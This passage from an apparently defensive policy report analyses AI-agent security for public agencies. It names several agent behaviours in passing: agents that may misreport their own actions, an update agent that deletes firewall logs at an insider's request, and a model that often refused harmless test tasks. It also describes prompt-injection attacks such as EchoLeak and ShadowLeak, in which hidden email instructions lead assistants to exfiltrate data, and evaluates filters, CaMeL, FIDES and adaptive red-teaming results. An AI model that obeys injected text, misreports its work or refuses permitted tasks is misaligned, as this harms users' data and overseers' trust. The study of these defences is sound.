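Microsoft reported no known theft from customers, and Aim knew of none. There probably was none, since Aim disclosed the flaw only after it was fixed, but outsiders cannot check Microsoft's records. The flaw was still serious. Microsoft rated its severity 9.3 out of 10, higher than the 7.5 from the US government's National Vulnerability Database, as *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* notes.

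The repair closed one route out of Copilot without solving the underlying problem. On 3 December 2026, the same research team, now part of Cato Networks, announced three more attacks that began with an unopened email. Simonovich (2026), in *ReLeak*, presents them as a sequel to EchoLeak. According to Faisal (2026), in *An Unread Email Could Turn Microsoft 365 Copilot Into a Data Thief*, each used a different exit:

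| Exit | Date of Microsoft's repair |
|---|---|
| Code that Copilot ran in a supposedly isolated environment | 17 September 2026 |
| Documents that Copilot created, which Microsoft's own software later processed | 11 November 2026 |
| Images that Microsoft's Bing service fetched | 15 November 2026 |

Cato had reported all three between 29 July and 20 August and knew of no affected customers. Two of the routes for stealing data relied on Copilot's ability to run code and create files, so each new feature may give an attacker another route. The Hacker News' *One-Click Microsoft 365 Copilot Flaw Could Have Let Attackers Steal Emails* (2026) reports that a separate flaw, SearchLeak, required the victim to click a genuine Microsoft link. Cato sells AI security products, so it has reason to stress Microsoft's lack of progress, but four more flaws in 2026 are good evidence for its view.

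### Confidential mail in Sent Items and Drafts

In early 2026, a fault caused Copilot Chat, the part of Copilot that answers questions in a chat window, to summarise emails labelled confidential even where administrators had set a data loss prevention (DLP) rule to block this. No attacker was involved. Customers reported the problem on 21 January 2026, according to Briefly's *Copilot Chat bug bypasses DLP on 'Confidential' email*, and Microsoft tracked it as CW1226324.

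An error in Microsoft's code caused the problem, which affected emails in users' own Sent Items and Drafts folders but not their inboxes. TechRadar's *Microsoft admits an Office bug exposed confidential user emails to Copilot* points out that sent replies often include the messages they answer. Copilot could therefore have summarised confidential text that other people had written.

Microsoft was distributing a fix by 10 February, so some customers probably had the fault for at least three weeks. The company later said it had deployed a configuration update to enterprise customers worldwide. It did not say in its public statement how many organisations were affected.

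Windows Report's *Microsoft 365 Copilot Bug Summarized Confidential Emails Despite DLP Policies* quotes that statement, in which Microsoft said the fault gave nobody access to information they weren't already authorised to see. This appears to be true, because each user could already open their own sent mail. Microsoft also said that its data protection policies "remained intact", which is harder to accept because Copilot did not apply the customers' rules, even though they were still in place.

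An organisation may have good reasons to keep an email away from Copilot even when the user can read it. For example, the exclusion limits what an attacker can steal with an injected instruction, because the attacker can only extract what Copilot puts in the model's input. If someone had found an attack like EchoLeak during those weeks, they could have been able to steal labelled emails from the two folders. No source reports that this happened.

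The fault was also hard to notice. *Code Error Allowed Copilot Chat to Expose Confidential Information* (Office365ITPros, 2026) is by an administrator who learned that his organisation was affected only when a reader left a comment. By then his organisation had received the fix. He tested it with a labelled email about a fictitious "Project Bunny", and Copilot replied that it had found an internal reference but could not disclose the contents. Copilot can therefore reveal that a confidential email exists even when the DLP rule works. The user in this test already knew about the email, but the same reply about a colleague's overshared file would reveal more.

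### The European Parliament turns features off

A support portal of Britain's National Health Service reposted Microsoft's notice about the mail fault so that its administrators could see it. The notice does not show that patient data was involved.

In February 2026, the European Parliament disabled AI features on the work devices of its members and their staff. Politico's *EU Parliament blocks AI tools over cyber, privacy fears* quotes an internal email in which the Parliament's technical support desk said that some features sent data to cloud services for tasks the device could have done itself. The Parliament was still assessing how much data reached the service providers, and considered it safer to keep the features off until it knew.

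The restriction was narrower than some headlines implied. ITdaily's *European Parliament blocks AI tools on staff mobile devices* reports that it covered AI that manufacturers build into devices, and that staff could still use AI inside applications such as email and calendars. If so, it may not have affected Copilot in Outlook. The Parliament declined to tell Politico which features it had disabled. Its stated reason for the restriction was uncertainty about cloud processing, not the Copilot fault, which became news in the same month.

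The measure was a precaution, and OECD's *European Parliament Disables AI Functions on Lawmakers' Devices Over Security Concerns* (2026) records no actual harm. Disabling a feature stops data from leaving the device through it, and the Parliament could restore each feature once it knew where the data went. But staff lose a tool they may find useful, and some may turn to personal phones, as several of the Australian interviewees warned.

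### Uploads by the acting head of CISA

The CISA case involved a public chatbot instead of a workplace assistant. Sakellariadis (2026) reported in Politico on 27 January that Madhu Gottumukkala, then the agency's acting director, had uploaded sensitive contracting documents to the public version of ChatGPT in the summer of 2025. Four officials at the Department of Homeland Security, CISA's parent department, said the uploads had triggered several automated security warnings. The department then reviewed whether the uploads had exposed government information, according to TechRepublic's *Trump's Acting Cyber Chief Allegedly Leaked Data to ChatGPT*.

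CISA has confirmed part of this account. In a statement in IBTimes UK's *Cyber Chief Madhu Gottumukkala Caught in ChatGPT Scandal*, the agency said that it blocks ChatGPT by default, that Gottumukkala, like some other employees, had a temporary exception, and that he last used ChatGPT in mid-July 2025. The statement conflicts with the officials' timeline but does not disprove it, although IBTimes UK concludes that it does. Senator Chuck Grassley asked Gottumukkala about the uploads in a letter of 5 February, but the letter cites Politico's report and so is not independent confirmation. The description of the documents as sensitive still depends on the four unnamed officials.

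Gottumukkala had permission to use ChatGPT, so this was not shadow AI. That permission exempted him from CISA's default block, the control most likely to have prevented the uploads. The remaining controls detected the uploads and led to a review, but by the officials' account the documents had already reached ChatGPT. CISA could have reduced the risk with a narrower exception, such as one that let approved staff type questions but not upload files.

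Alerts like CISA's would also be much less useful against an attack on Copilot. They detect documents leaving an agency's network, but an agency that uses Microsoft 365 already stores its files in Microsoft's cloud. In an attack called ShadowLeak, researchers used a hidden instruction in an email to make ChatGPT's research agent send private mail to an outside address. The request came from OpenAI's servers, so the victim's computer and network might have no record of it. The attack succeeded every time in the researchers' repeated tests, according to *Compositional Threat Analysis*.

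### Which controls depend on Copilot

A control is more dependable if it still works when the assistant makes a mistake or follows an attacker's instructions. The table separates the controls in these cases by whether they would still work then.

| Control | Depends on the assistant? | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Permissions on files and mail | No | Worked, but allowed everything the employee could open |
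| DLP rule excluding labelled mail from Copilot | Yes | Failed in two folders because of a code error |
| Injection filter and removal of links | Yes | EchoLeak bypassed both |
| Browser's list of approved addresses | No | Allowed a Microsoft service that passed data to the attacker |
| CISA's default block on ChatGPT | No | Did not apply, because of an exception |
| CISA's upload alerts | No | Detected the uploads but did not stop them |
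| The Parliament's disabling of AI features | No | Stops transfers through those features |

The browser's list and CISA's block were independent controls, but both failed because they were set too loosely. Still, an agency can inspect and correct a permission or a network block itself, but agencies had to wait for Microsoft to fix the DLP fault and EchoLeak.

How well encryption protects a file from Copilot depends on the employee's rights to it. Someone with no rights to an encrypted file can't read it, whatever Copilot does. But an employee with VIEW and not EXTRACT can read the file on screen, so the protection depends on the software blocking copying. Microsoft says Copilot applies these restrictions as its other Office programs do. For the most sensitive files, it is safer to give an employee no access than to grant VIEW and rely on Copilot to withhold the contents.

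Microsoft generally holds that AI should inherit the security controls of the environment it works in. Customers then don't have to build a second set of permissions, but Copilot also inherits any mistakes in the existing ones. Microsoft's own IT department adds stricter rules for agents. Each autonomous agent has its own identity, several named owners and only the access its task requires, and it cannot change a protected file's label to finish a job.

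Customers now have other DLP options besides the rule that failed in January. In a 2026 notice, Microsoft lists rules that can block prompts containing sensitive information, stop Copilot from using those prompts in web searches, and exclude emails from outside the organisation. The last rule is the most relevant to EchoLeak, because it would keep the attacker's message from reaching the model. But most of the letters the benefits agency needs help with come from outside, so Copilot could no longer help with them. The agency could apply the rule only to staff who handle the most sensitive files and rarely deal with the public. Like the rule that failed, these rules depend on Microsoft's software applying them correctly.

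Another setting stops Office programs from sending labelled content to Copilot. It acts earlier than a DLP rule, but it may not prevent Copilot Chat from finding the same document through a search.

Agencies can check some of this themselves by repeating the Project Bunny test. An administrator could put a fictitious labelled email in the inbox, Sent Items and Drafts of a test account, place labelled files on several shared sites, and ask Copilot about them every day. A script could raise an alarm whenever an answer included their contents. If an affected organisation had run this test in January, it could have discovered the mail fault within a day and switched Copilot Chat off until Microsoft repaired it. The test would not reveal an attack like EchoLeak, which requires instructions that the administrator hasn't thought of. An agency's best protection against such attacks is to keep the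 files that would do the most damage if leaked out of reach of any account that uses Copilot, for example by giving the few staff who need them a second account without it.

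## Tests of runtime defences against injected instructions

Keeping the most damaging files away from an assistant limits what an attacker can steal, but the assistant still has to read emails and letters from strangers. Runtime controls against prompt injection take one of two approaches. Detection uses a filter or a second model to flag dangerous inputs or outputs. Restriction by design limits what untrusted data can cause, regardless of the model's output. This follows David C's advice to rely on fixed, non-AI limits. EchoLeak got past one company's filter. Researchers have measured how often other filters fail and how much useful work restriction prevents.

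Many of these tests use AgentDojo, an open-source test set from researchers at ETH Zurich. It simulates an office, a bank, a travel service and a workspace in the messaging program Slack, and gives an AI agent tools for each. The agent attempts 97 ordinary tasks, such as paying a bill. In the attack tests, the data it reads also contains instructions for a harmful task, such as sending a colleague a malicious link. Researchers count how many ordinary tasks the agent completes and how often it carries out the harmful ones.

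### Sending a file with CaMeL

Suppose a caseworker at the benefits agency asks an assistant to send a case summary to the address in a housing adviser's latest email. An attacker has tampered with the email, adding an instruction to use a different address. An unprotected assistant reads the request and the email together, and may send the summary to the attacker.

Willison (2025), in *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks*, explains a defence that Debenedetti and colleagues introduced that year in a Google DeepMind paper. CaMeL develops Willison's own 2023 proposal to separate the model that plans from the model that reads untrusted text. It would handle the caseworker's request in five steps:

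1. A planning model reads the request but not the email. It writes a short program in a restricted form of the Python language: fetch the email, extract the address, fetch the summary, send the summary to that address.
2. CaMeL's interpreter, which is ordinary software, runs the program. It fetches the email and stores it without showing it to the planning model.
3. A second, quarantined model reads the email and returns an address. It has no tools, so it cannot send anything.
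4. The interpreter tags each value with its source and with the people who may read it. The address came from an email, so the interpreter treats it as untrusted.
5. Before sending the summary, the interpreter checks the agency's policy on outgoing mail. If the policy requires a trusted recipient, the interpreter blocks the message or asks the caseworker to approve it.

The planning model finishes the program before any model reads the email, so an injected instruction cannot add a step, such as forwarding other case files. The instruction can still make the quarantined model return the attacker's address. Willison's 2023 design had this weakness. CaMeL's tags and policy checks are meant to correct it.

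The tags show where the address came from but not whether it is right. If the adviser's usual address is on the agency's list of trusted contacts, the system sends the summary without asking for approval. If the adviser has a new address, the caseworker sees the same approval request as she would for the attacker's address, and may have to telephone the adviser to check it.

CaMeL also checks each action separately, so it can miss violations of rules about the order of actions. *CaMeLoT* (Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues, 2026) adds a check of the whole plan before any of it runs. The researchers wrote seven unsafe plans for an agent that helps a computer security team, including one that disconnected a machine without approval. Their extension caught all seven, while a simplified version of CaMeL caught one. They chose rules whose violations they expected CaMeL to miss, but a plant operator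 might well want to enforce a rule such as "get approval before disconnecting anything".

### How FIDES labels data

Microsoft's FIDES, which Costa, Köpf and colleagues (2025), in *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control*, describe, attaches two labels to every piece of data. An integrity label marks it as trusted or untrusted, and a confidentiality label lists who may read it. When the agent combines two items, the result takes the stricter label of each kind. It is untrusted if either item was, and only people who may read both items may read it. For example, if Ana, Ben and Carla may read the case summary, and Ben, Carla and Dev may read the email, the readers of a note based on both are:

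{Ana, Ben, Carla} ∩ {Ben, Carla, Dev} = {Ben, Carla}

Like most agents but unlike CaMeL, FIDES chooses each step after receiving the result of the last one. It would fetch the adviser's email, store the untrusted text in a variable and give the planning model only the variable's name. The planning model would call a quarantined model to extract the address into a second variable, then issue a request to send the summary to the address in that variable.

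Ordinary software would then compare the labels with the agency's policy. One possible policy allows a consequential action only if no untrusted data has influenced it, which would block the message. Another allows data to leave only if every recipient is already permitted to read it. The summary could then go to an adviser with access to the case, but not to the attacker. The second policy suits the benefits agency better, as long as its lists of permitted readers are correct.

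Some tasks depend on what the untrusted text says. For example, a caseworker might ask the assistant to arrange a meeting only if the adviser's email requests one. In FIDES, the planning model can send the quarantined model a yes-or-no question to check for a request. An attacker could still cause a false "yes" and a pointless meeting, but a one-word answer can't carry further instructions. If the planning model reads the whole email instead, FIDES treats the model's later decisions as untrusted and restricts its actions.

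Neither design checks whether a text is true. Costa and colleagues acknowledge that an email could make the quarantined model produce an empty summary. Both designs would also be unreliable against the CSIRO review's hypothetical attack on a power operator, because the assistant there gives bad advice but takes no action that a policy could block.

### Tasks completed with and without restriction

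Costa and colleagues tested FIDES on AgentDojo using OpenAI's GPT-4o. They also tested a simpler agent that tracked labels and checked policies but did not hide untrusted text in variables. The table shows the share of ordinary tasks each agent completed when there was no attack.

| Environment | No defence | Labels and policy checks only | FIDES |
|---|---|---|---|
| Office | 75.0% | 37.0% | 59.0% |
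| Travel | 70.0% | 73.0% | 41.0% |
| Banking | 98.8% | 37.5% | 52.5% |
| Slack | 93.3% | 20.0% | 47.6% |
| Average | 84.3% | 41.9% | 50.0% |

Excluding cases that AgentDojo had misjudged, the undefended agent carried out 152 injected tasks, while both protected agents carried out none. FIDES completed more ordinary tasks than the simpler protected agent, except in travel, where GPT-4o often misused the variables. Using OpenAI's o1, a stronger reasoning model, raised FIDES's travel score to 68%.

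A better model cannot recover all the lost tasks, because many of the banking tasks ask the agent to read a file and follow the instructions in it, which the defence is designed to prevent. A benefits agency would have similar tasks, such as updating a claimant's address when she writes to say she has moved.

CaMeL also leaves many tasks unfinished. In the test by Nikolaou and colleagues, it completed 49 of AgentDojo's 97 tasks with Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model. They did not run the same model without a defence, but *The LLMbda Calculus* (2026) compares CaMeL with its policies on and off. It reports that CaMeL completed 37.5% of the banking tasks with its policies on and about twice as many with them off. The researchers' own design matched the higher score with its policies on, and attacks against it succeeded in only two of 1,296 runs. If other teams can repeat this result outside the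 banking tasks, much of the drop in completed tasks may come from CaMeL's particular design rather than from restriction itself.

### Newer models and several agents

Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues tested CaMeL with newer models in *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (October 2026). They divided AgentDojo's tools among several agents, one of which gave orders to the others, and ran 949 attacks against each model.

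| Model | Attacks that succeeded without CaMeL | With CaMeL on each agent |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 1.5% | 0.0% |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| GPT-4.1 | 36.1% | 0.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 24.6% | 0.4% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 2.1% | 0.0% |

The two strongest models hardly needed CaMeL in this test, but the attacks were fixed and came from a well-known collection. Flash Lite's low figure is less reassuring because the model completed only 27.8% of the ordinary tasks and was probably too weak to carry out many of the attackers' tasks either.

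All the attacks that still succeeded passed from one agent to another. The coordinating agent copied text from a web page into an order, and the receiving agent treated the whole order as trusted. When Peters-Gill and colleagues sent untrusted values separately from orders, no attack succeeded. But they had switched off CaMeL's policies on outgoing data, so their results do not show how well CaMeL would handle the housing adviser's swapped address.

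The same researchers tested CaMeL on AssetOpsBench, a set of tasks about industrial equipment such as chillers. CaMeL reduced the share of tasks completed by 21.6 percentage points on average, and by 13.4 points for Fable 5 and GPT-5.5. It failed mostly because it had to write its plan before seeing any data. In several cases, an agent could not find readings for the requested machine or dates, so it returned readings for similar ones, and the coordinating agent continued without detecting the substitution. In a plant, this could lead an engineer to service the wrong chiller.

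### Counting approvals as well as tasks

In *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy*, Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues (2026) argue that tests like these exaggerate how much restrictions hinder agents. The undefended agents can act freely, but many real agents ask a person before doing anything consequential. The researchers, who are mostly from Microsoft, therefore counted the AgentDojo tasks that an agent finished without asking anyone. With OpenAI's o3-mini, an agent that asked before every consequential action finished 24.3% of tasks unaided. FIDES finished 50.1%, and its successor Prudentia, whose planning model is given the policies so that it can plan to comply with them, finished 59.1%.

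This comparison is fairer for a benefits agency, which would probably not let an agent change bank details unsupervised. The gain varies by model. With o4-mini, Prudentia needed about 19 approvals across all the tasks it completed, while FIDES needed about 37 but completed slightly more tasks.

Prudentia reduces the number of approvals partly by asking the user to trust a whole document. If an email lists ten tasks, the user can approve the email once instead of each task separately. But a careless approval lets through any instruction an attacker has added to the genuine ones. Kolluri and colleagues assume that people would approve safe actions and stop harmful ones, but they warn that frequent requests lead people to approve without thinking.

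### Error rates of injection filters

A filter is easier to install than CaMeL or FIDES because it requires no changes to the agent or the model. It reads each tool's output, such as an email or a database record, and blocks anything that looks like an attack. *Passing the Test You Trained On* (Liu, 2026) tested 15 openly available filters and two general-purpose LLMs that judged whether each output contained an attack.

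Liu first ran the correct tool calls for the tasks in AgentDojo and τ-bench with no attack present, so any alarm was false. τ-bench simulates customer service at a shop and an airline. The filters' false-alarm rates ranged from zero to more than 90%. One popular filter, ProtectAI v2, flagged 30.1% of the harmless AgentDojo outputs. This would have stopped 69.1% of the tasks, because one false alarm is enough to stop a task. Another filter, PIGuard, gave its highest danger score to the message "Password updated."

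Liu then adjusted each filter to flag 1% of harmless outputs and measured the share of attacks it caught. The third test set, BIPIA, contains emails, tables and computer code.

| Filter | AgentDojo | τ-bench | BIPIA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Horizon-Labs | 82.2% | 100.0% | 37.7% |
| Wolf Defender | 73.8% | 90.8% | 3.5% |
| Prompt Guard 2 (larger version) | 69.4% | 57.9% | 10.4% |
| Prismor | 72.2% | 15.2% | 4.0% |
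| PIGuard | 2.1% | 52.7% | 95.1% |
| Llama 3.1 8B as a judge | 55.3% | 78.3% | 8.3% |

An agency that chose a filter by its BIPIA score would pick PIGuard, which missed nearly every attack in AgentDojo. PIGuard's training data included 1,116 examples from BIPIA, though not the attacks used in Liu's test. Filters generally did best on text that resembled their training data.

False-alarm rates were more consistent between AgentDojo and τ-bench, and they are easier for an agency to measure. The benefits agency could run a month of old letters through a filter on its own computers and count the alarms. Some of the alarms might be real attacks, but there would probably be few enough to check by hand. Commercial filters might perform better than those in the table, but Liu did not test any.

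Harmless text about security is especially likely to trigger false alarms. *PIDS-Bench* (2026) reports that two filters trained to detect injections flagged 38% and 47% of difficult harmless inputs. Prompt Guard 2 and Llama Guard 3 flagged 15% and 18%, but they missed far more attacks. Adjusting the threshold did not fix this for the first two filters, because their wrong classifications often had high confidence scores. A government security team that discusses attacks by email would probably see many false alarms.

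### One hundred attacks in a million requests

*Prompt Injection Detection is Regime-Dependent* (2026) warns that harmless prompts often make up most real traffic, so even a modest false-alarm rate can make a filter unusable. For example, if 100 out of 1,000,000 requests are hostile, a filter that catches 95% of attacks and wrongly flags 1% of harmless requests would flag 95 hostile requests and 9,999 harmless ones.

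| | Total | Flagged | Not flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hostile | 100 | 95 | 5 |
| Harmless | 999,900 | 9,999 | 989,901 |
| All requests | 1,000,000 | 10,094 | 989,906 |

The chance that an alert is real is:

95 / 10,094 ≈ 0.94%

Staff would therefore review about 106 alerts for each attack they found, and five attacks would still get through.

At 25,000 letters a day, the DWP's scanner would reach a million in 40 days. With these error rates, a filter on that traffic would raise about 252 alerts a day, of which two or three would be real. At five minutes per alert, checking them would take 21 hours of staff time a day, or three or four full-time reviewers. Those reviewers might soon start to dismiss alerts without reading them properly.

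A filter that caught 99% of attacks would not reduce this workload, because it would find four more attacks and raise just as many false alarms. Cutting the false-alarm rate to 0.1% would reduce the total to about 27 alerts a day, which one person could check in a little over two hours. However, making a given filter less sensitive to reduce false alarms usually makes it miss more attacks.

If the agency blocked flagged letters automatically instead of reviewing them, it would reject about 250 harmless letters a day, perhaps including some from claimants in urgent need. Automatic blocking would disrupt the work of agents more, because they read several outputs for each task. If each harmless task involves ten outputs and the filter has an independent 1% chance of wrongly flagging each one, it will interrupt 1 − 0.99¹⁰, or about 9.6%, of these tasks.

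Restricting an agent's actions also interrupts people, but only when the agent is about to do something the policy forbids. The request can then go to the caseworker who set the task, and she is better placed to judge it than a reviewer who sees only a suspicious paragraph.

### Attackers who adapt

Liu used fixed attacks and cautions that an attacker who knew the filter would get more past it. *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations*, published in January 2025 by the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) at the US standards institute NIST, reports a similar effect in tests of a model's own resistance to injected instructions. In AgentDojo tests of an agent that used Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the strongest existing attack succeeded 11% of the time. Specialists from CAISI and the UK AI Security Institute then developed new attacks for that model, and the strongest succeeded 81% of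 the time on tasks they had not used during development.

Trying each attack 25 times also raised CAISI's average success rate on a set of five harmful tasks from 57% to 80%. The risk is probably greater for a public chatbot that answers at once than for a benefits agency that receives paper letters, because someone who posts letters gets fewer attempts and may never learn whether one worked.

Models newer than Claude 3.5 Sonnet also have weaknesses. CAISI's *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition* reports on a contest in which more than 400 people made over 250,000 attempts to hijack agents based on 13 leading models. They succeeded at least once against every model. Some models were much more resistant than others, though more capable models were not always safer.

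Many dedicated defences fail in the same way. Kolluri and colleagues cite a 2025 study in which attackers who adapted their methods defeated a combination of two defences every time, and defeated 12 others with similar ease. All these defences relied on a model or filter to recognise or resist an attack. Willison argues that stopping 99% of attacks is not good enough, because attackers will look for the remaining 1%. He is right about attackers who can keep trying, but a filter can still stop crude attacks and alert staff to them.

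Restriction should hold up better, because rewording an instruction does not change the label on the data. *Only What You've Signed up For* (2026) reports that no adaptive attack on AgentDojo succeeded against its restricted agent. However, the researchers gave the agent an ideal policy for each task, and a real organisation would have to write its own. Attackers can also look for mistakes in the software that enforces the policy. For example, Peters-Gill and colleagues explain that CaMeL's interpreter can leave a value marked as trusted when it depends on untrusted data. This is an ordinary programming fault, so developers can find and fix it more easily than they can make a model resist every possible wording.

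### What the tests leave out

In the FIDES tests, Costa and colleagues marked a field as untrusted if at least one AgentDojo attack used it. A benefits agency does not know where an attack will appear, so it would have to mark almost everything that claimants send as untrusted, and FIDES would then block more of the agency's work. FIDES would also inherit any mistakes in the agency's permissions, as Copilot does.

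Somebody must also write the policies and keep them current. Willison, who has worked in software security for two decades, doubts that ordinary users can do this well and says he finds it difficult himself. *Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025) describes CaMeL as an academic prototype and lists work needed before regulated organisations could use it, including formal proofs and protection against leaks through the program's timing.

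Real data is messier than the records in these tests. Liu found that removing the field names from AgentDojo's records cut PIGuard's false alarm rate from 20.0% to 6.7%. Scanned handwriting, old database exports and equipment logs could change a filter's error rates just as much, in either direction. Models may also behave differently when a task looks like a test. Claude Fable 5 often refused harmless tasks in the AgentDojo experiments, possibly because it associated them with attacks.

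The gap is wider for industrial plants. AssetOpsBench contains questions about industrial equipment, but a wrong answer causes no damage and no operator is waiting for a reply. A plant operator would need to know how long each check takes and what happens when the defence blocks an urgent command.

The specialists whom Gekker and colleagues consulted ranked specifications for thorough attack testing as the second most cost-effective task in AI security. Some of the researchers work for a company that sells such tests, but the laboratory results support the recommendation. A useful specification would require testers to adapt their attacks to the system and to count both the attacks it stops and the ordinary tasks it blocks. The benefits agency could count the blocked tasks itself by running a restricted assistant on copies of real cases for a month, with its sending and editing tools disconnected,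 and recording each task it could not finish without approval.

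## The 2026 allied guidance on AI agents

On 1 May 2026, the Australian Signals Directorate published *Careful adoption of agentic AI services*, which it wrote with CISA, NSA and the British, Canadian and New Zealand cyber security centres. Crowell & Moring's *American and Allied Cyber Agencies Issue First Joint Guidance* (2026) describes it as the first guidance specifically on agents from the Five Eyes, the intelligence alliance of those five countries. The agencies recommend caution similar to starting with a month-long trial in which an assistant's sending and editing tools are disconnected. They worry about attackers who gain control of an agent and about agents that cause harm without an attacker.

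### A procurement agent with too much access

In the agencies' first hypothetical example, an organisation lets an agent approve purchases and correspond with suppliers. For convenience, it gives the agent broad access to finance systems, email and contract files, and reviews that access only at the start. Other agents come to rely on the procurement agent's output without checking it.

An attacker then compromises a minor tool that the agent uses and gains access to everything the agent can access. The attacker uses carefully worded requests to get the agent to change contracts and approve payments. This triggers no alerts, and the activity looks in the logs like a trusted agent's usual work, which delays discovery.

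Security specialists call this a confused deputy problem, in which someone with few privileges gets a program with more privileges to act for them, without any hacking. In another of the agencies' examples, an agent that installs software updates can write to any file on the company's devices. An insider asks it to install a patch and tidy up the firewall logs, and the agent deletes the logs. The insider wasn't allowed to delete them, but the agent had permission to, and nothing in the system checked who had made the request.

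### The same attack with the recommended controls

Suppose the benefits agency has a procurement agent, and the minor tool looks up delivery dates. An attacker wants to divert a £40,000 payment to a new bank account. The table shows several ways the attacker could try to do this and the control that should stop each one.

| Attacker's step | Control | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Replaces the delivery tool with an altered version | Approved list of tools and versions | The agent cannot use a version that staff have not approved |
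| Sends orders from a fake procurement agent | Separate cryptographic identity for each agent | The fake lacks the real agent's secret key, so other systems reject its messages |
| Takes over a forgotten test agent that still has access | Registry checked against live agents | Staff find the unlisted agent, and other systems refuse to deal with it |
| Copies the agent's access credential to use that night | Short-lived credentials | The credential expired when the delivery check ended |
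| Makes the real agent change the supplier's bank details | Central access decision for every request | The policy lets the agent read contracts during a delivery check, but not change them |
| Makes the real agent approve the payment | Human approval at points the agency chose | A finance officer notices the new account and telephones the supplier |
| Makes the real agent delete the evidence | Logs the agent cannot write to | The record survives |

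The first few controls make it harder to impersonate an agent. Each agent has its own keys or certificates, and when it contacts another agent or a service, both sides prove who they are. The registry links each identity to a role. An attacker could use a stolen token for months if it never expired, so credentials expire when the task ends.

However, the attacker in the agencies' example works through the real agent, which has a valid identity, is listed in the registry and holds a fresh credential. The central access decision and the human approval are therefore the controls most likely to protect the £40,000.

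A single central service decides whether to allow each request when it arrives, based on which agent sent it and what action it is requesting. The agencies illustrate the alternative with a customer support agent whose permissions the organisation checked only at start-up. After an attacker compromised its scheduling component, the agent kept relying on the saved approval and opened account functions that should have needed a new check. But a central service can only apply the policies someone has written, a limitation it shares with CaMeL and FIDES. If the policy lets the procurement agent update bank details because suppliers sometimes change banks, the service will also approve the attacker's change.

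The approved tool list works best for software that the agency installs itself. Under the guidance, organisations should regularly verify that the listed tools are secure. But if the delivery tool runs on a supplier's computers, the agency can't confirm which version is running any better than it can for a hosted model.

The agencies say that system designers or operators, never the agent, should decide which actions need human approval. Otherwise an injected instruction could cause the agent to treat a payment as not needing approval. Their examples of actions that should require approval include resetting a system, sending data out of the network and deleting critical records. The finance officer reviewing an action also needs information that does not come from the agent. If she sees only the agent's summary, "routine update to supplier record", she will probably approve the action.

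For actions with moderate stakes, the agencies suggest approval by several agents instead of a person. Agents that run on the same model and read the same tampered contract are likely to make the same mistake, which weakens this safeguard.

Protecting the logs from deletion would solve only part of the problem in the example. Nobody had altered them, and they looked legitimate because the trusted agent really did approve the payments. An investigator would also need to know why the agent approved them. The agencies recommend recording which tools an agent used and what information it retrieved. In this case, the log would show that the new account number had arrived in a reply about a delivery date.

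### What monitoring covers

The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners want operators to monitor an agent's internal processes as well as its inputs and outputs. At the benefits agency, this would cover:

- prompts and retrieved text, which might contain a hidden instruction
- tool calls, such as a request to the payment system in the middle of a delivery check
- memory, the notes an agent keeps between tasks, where a false bank account number could lie unused for weeks
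- changes to identities and privileges, such as a new right to edit contracts
- goals, which software compares with an approved version before the agent starts work

Operators should also look for differences between what an agent says it will do and what it does. The agencies warn that agents may misreport their actions, so they recommend several independent monitoring systems that check an agent's reports against system logs. For example, a payment system's record is better evidence of a payment than the agent's account of it. When monitoring detects something unusual, preset rules can automatically pause the agent or reduce its permissions.

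The agencies acknowledge that logging agents' activity is difficult. Agents produce long chains of reasoning and read large amounts of text, so their logs are enormous, and much of the content is repetitive or irrelevant. The agencies ask for logs that are both comprehensive and storage-efficient, but they don't explain what an operator can safely leave out. Investigators also can't reliably replay an incident from the logs, because an agent may act differently when it receives the same prompt again.

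Agents can also act faster than people can review their work. Breaking Defense's *Pentagon workers vibe-code 100,000 AI 'agents' to use on unclassified networks* (2026) reports that US Defense Department staff were running about 180,000 agent sessions a week in April. Spending five minutes reviewing each session would take 15,000 hours a week, or 375 full-time staff. Software therefore has to do most of the monitoring, and it will raise false alarms, as injection filters do. For payments, making the agent wait for approval is safer than relying on someone to spot a problem in time.

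Finally, tools may operate outside the boundary the organisation monitors. The benefits agency's logs would show its agent's question to the delivery tool and the tool's answer, but not where else the tool sent the question. A compromised tool could leak data this way. The agency could limit the damage by giving the tool only an order number.

### Increasing an agent's autonomy in stages

The agencies recommend graduated autonomy, in which an organisation gives an agent more freedom as it learns how the agent behaves. They do not set out the stages. At the benefits agency, the procurement agent might start by drafting orders for staff to send. It could then send routine questions to suppliers, and later place orders below £200 with suppliers the agency already uses. Staff would grant each new permission through the central access service and could withdraw it there after a failure.

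Deciding when the agent is ready for the next stage of autonomy is much harder. The agencies advise organisations to base this decision on continuous evaluation, but they give no thresholds. They also concede that many existing evaluations are sensitive to small changes in wording and only partly reflect real conditions, which makes it "nearly impossible" to validate an agent's security reliably.

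A record of live use would help, but it builds up slowly. If the agent placed 300 orders without a serious error, the agency could be 95% confident only that the error rate was below about 1%. That estimate would hold only while conditions stayed the same, and the agency would learn little from months without an attack about how the agent would respond to one.

Some limits should therefore stay in place however good an agent's record is. The agencies recommend judging actions by their potential impact, likelihood and reversibility. By that standard, it is reasonable to let an agent place an order that can be cancelled the next day, but not to let it change bank details.

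### "Low-risk and non-sensitive tasks"

The agencies observe that agents increasingly support mission-critical work in critical infrastructure and defence, but advise organisations to use them only for "low-risk and non-sensitive tasks". These positions are compatible, since the observation describes current practice without endorsing it. However, the agencies never tell organisations that already use agents for sensitive work to withdraw them. They instead offer dozens of controls, including human approval for high-stakes actions, which would hardly be necessary if everyone followed the advice. They also use the example of a procurement agent that handles contracts and payments.

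The advice is also less strict in other places. In their conclusion, the agencies tell organisations to begin with low-risk tasks, which implies that organisations may move on to others later. In its announcement, CISA (2026) warns against giving agents broad access to sensitive data but leaves out the sentence containing the word "only". The Canadian edition, the Canadian Centre for Cyber Security's *Careful adoption of agentic AI* (2026), still included that sentence after a revision on 10 September. The most coherent reading is that the agencies want a limit until standards and tests improve, and offer the controls to reduce the damage where organisations exceed it.

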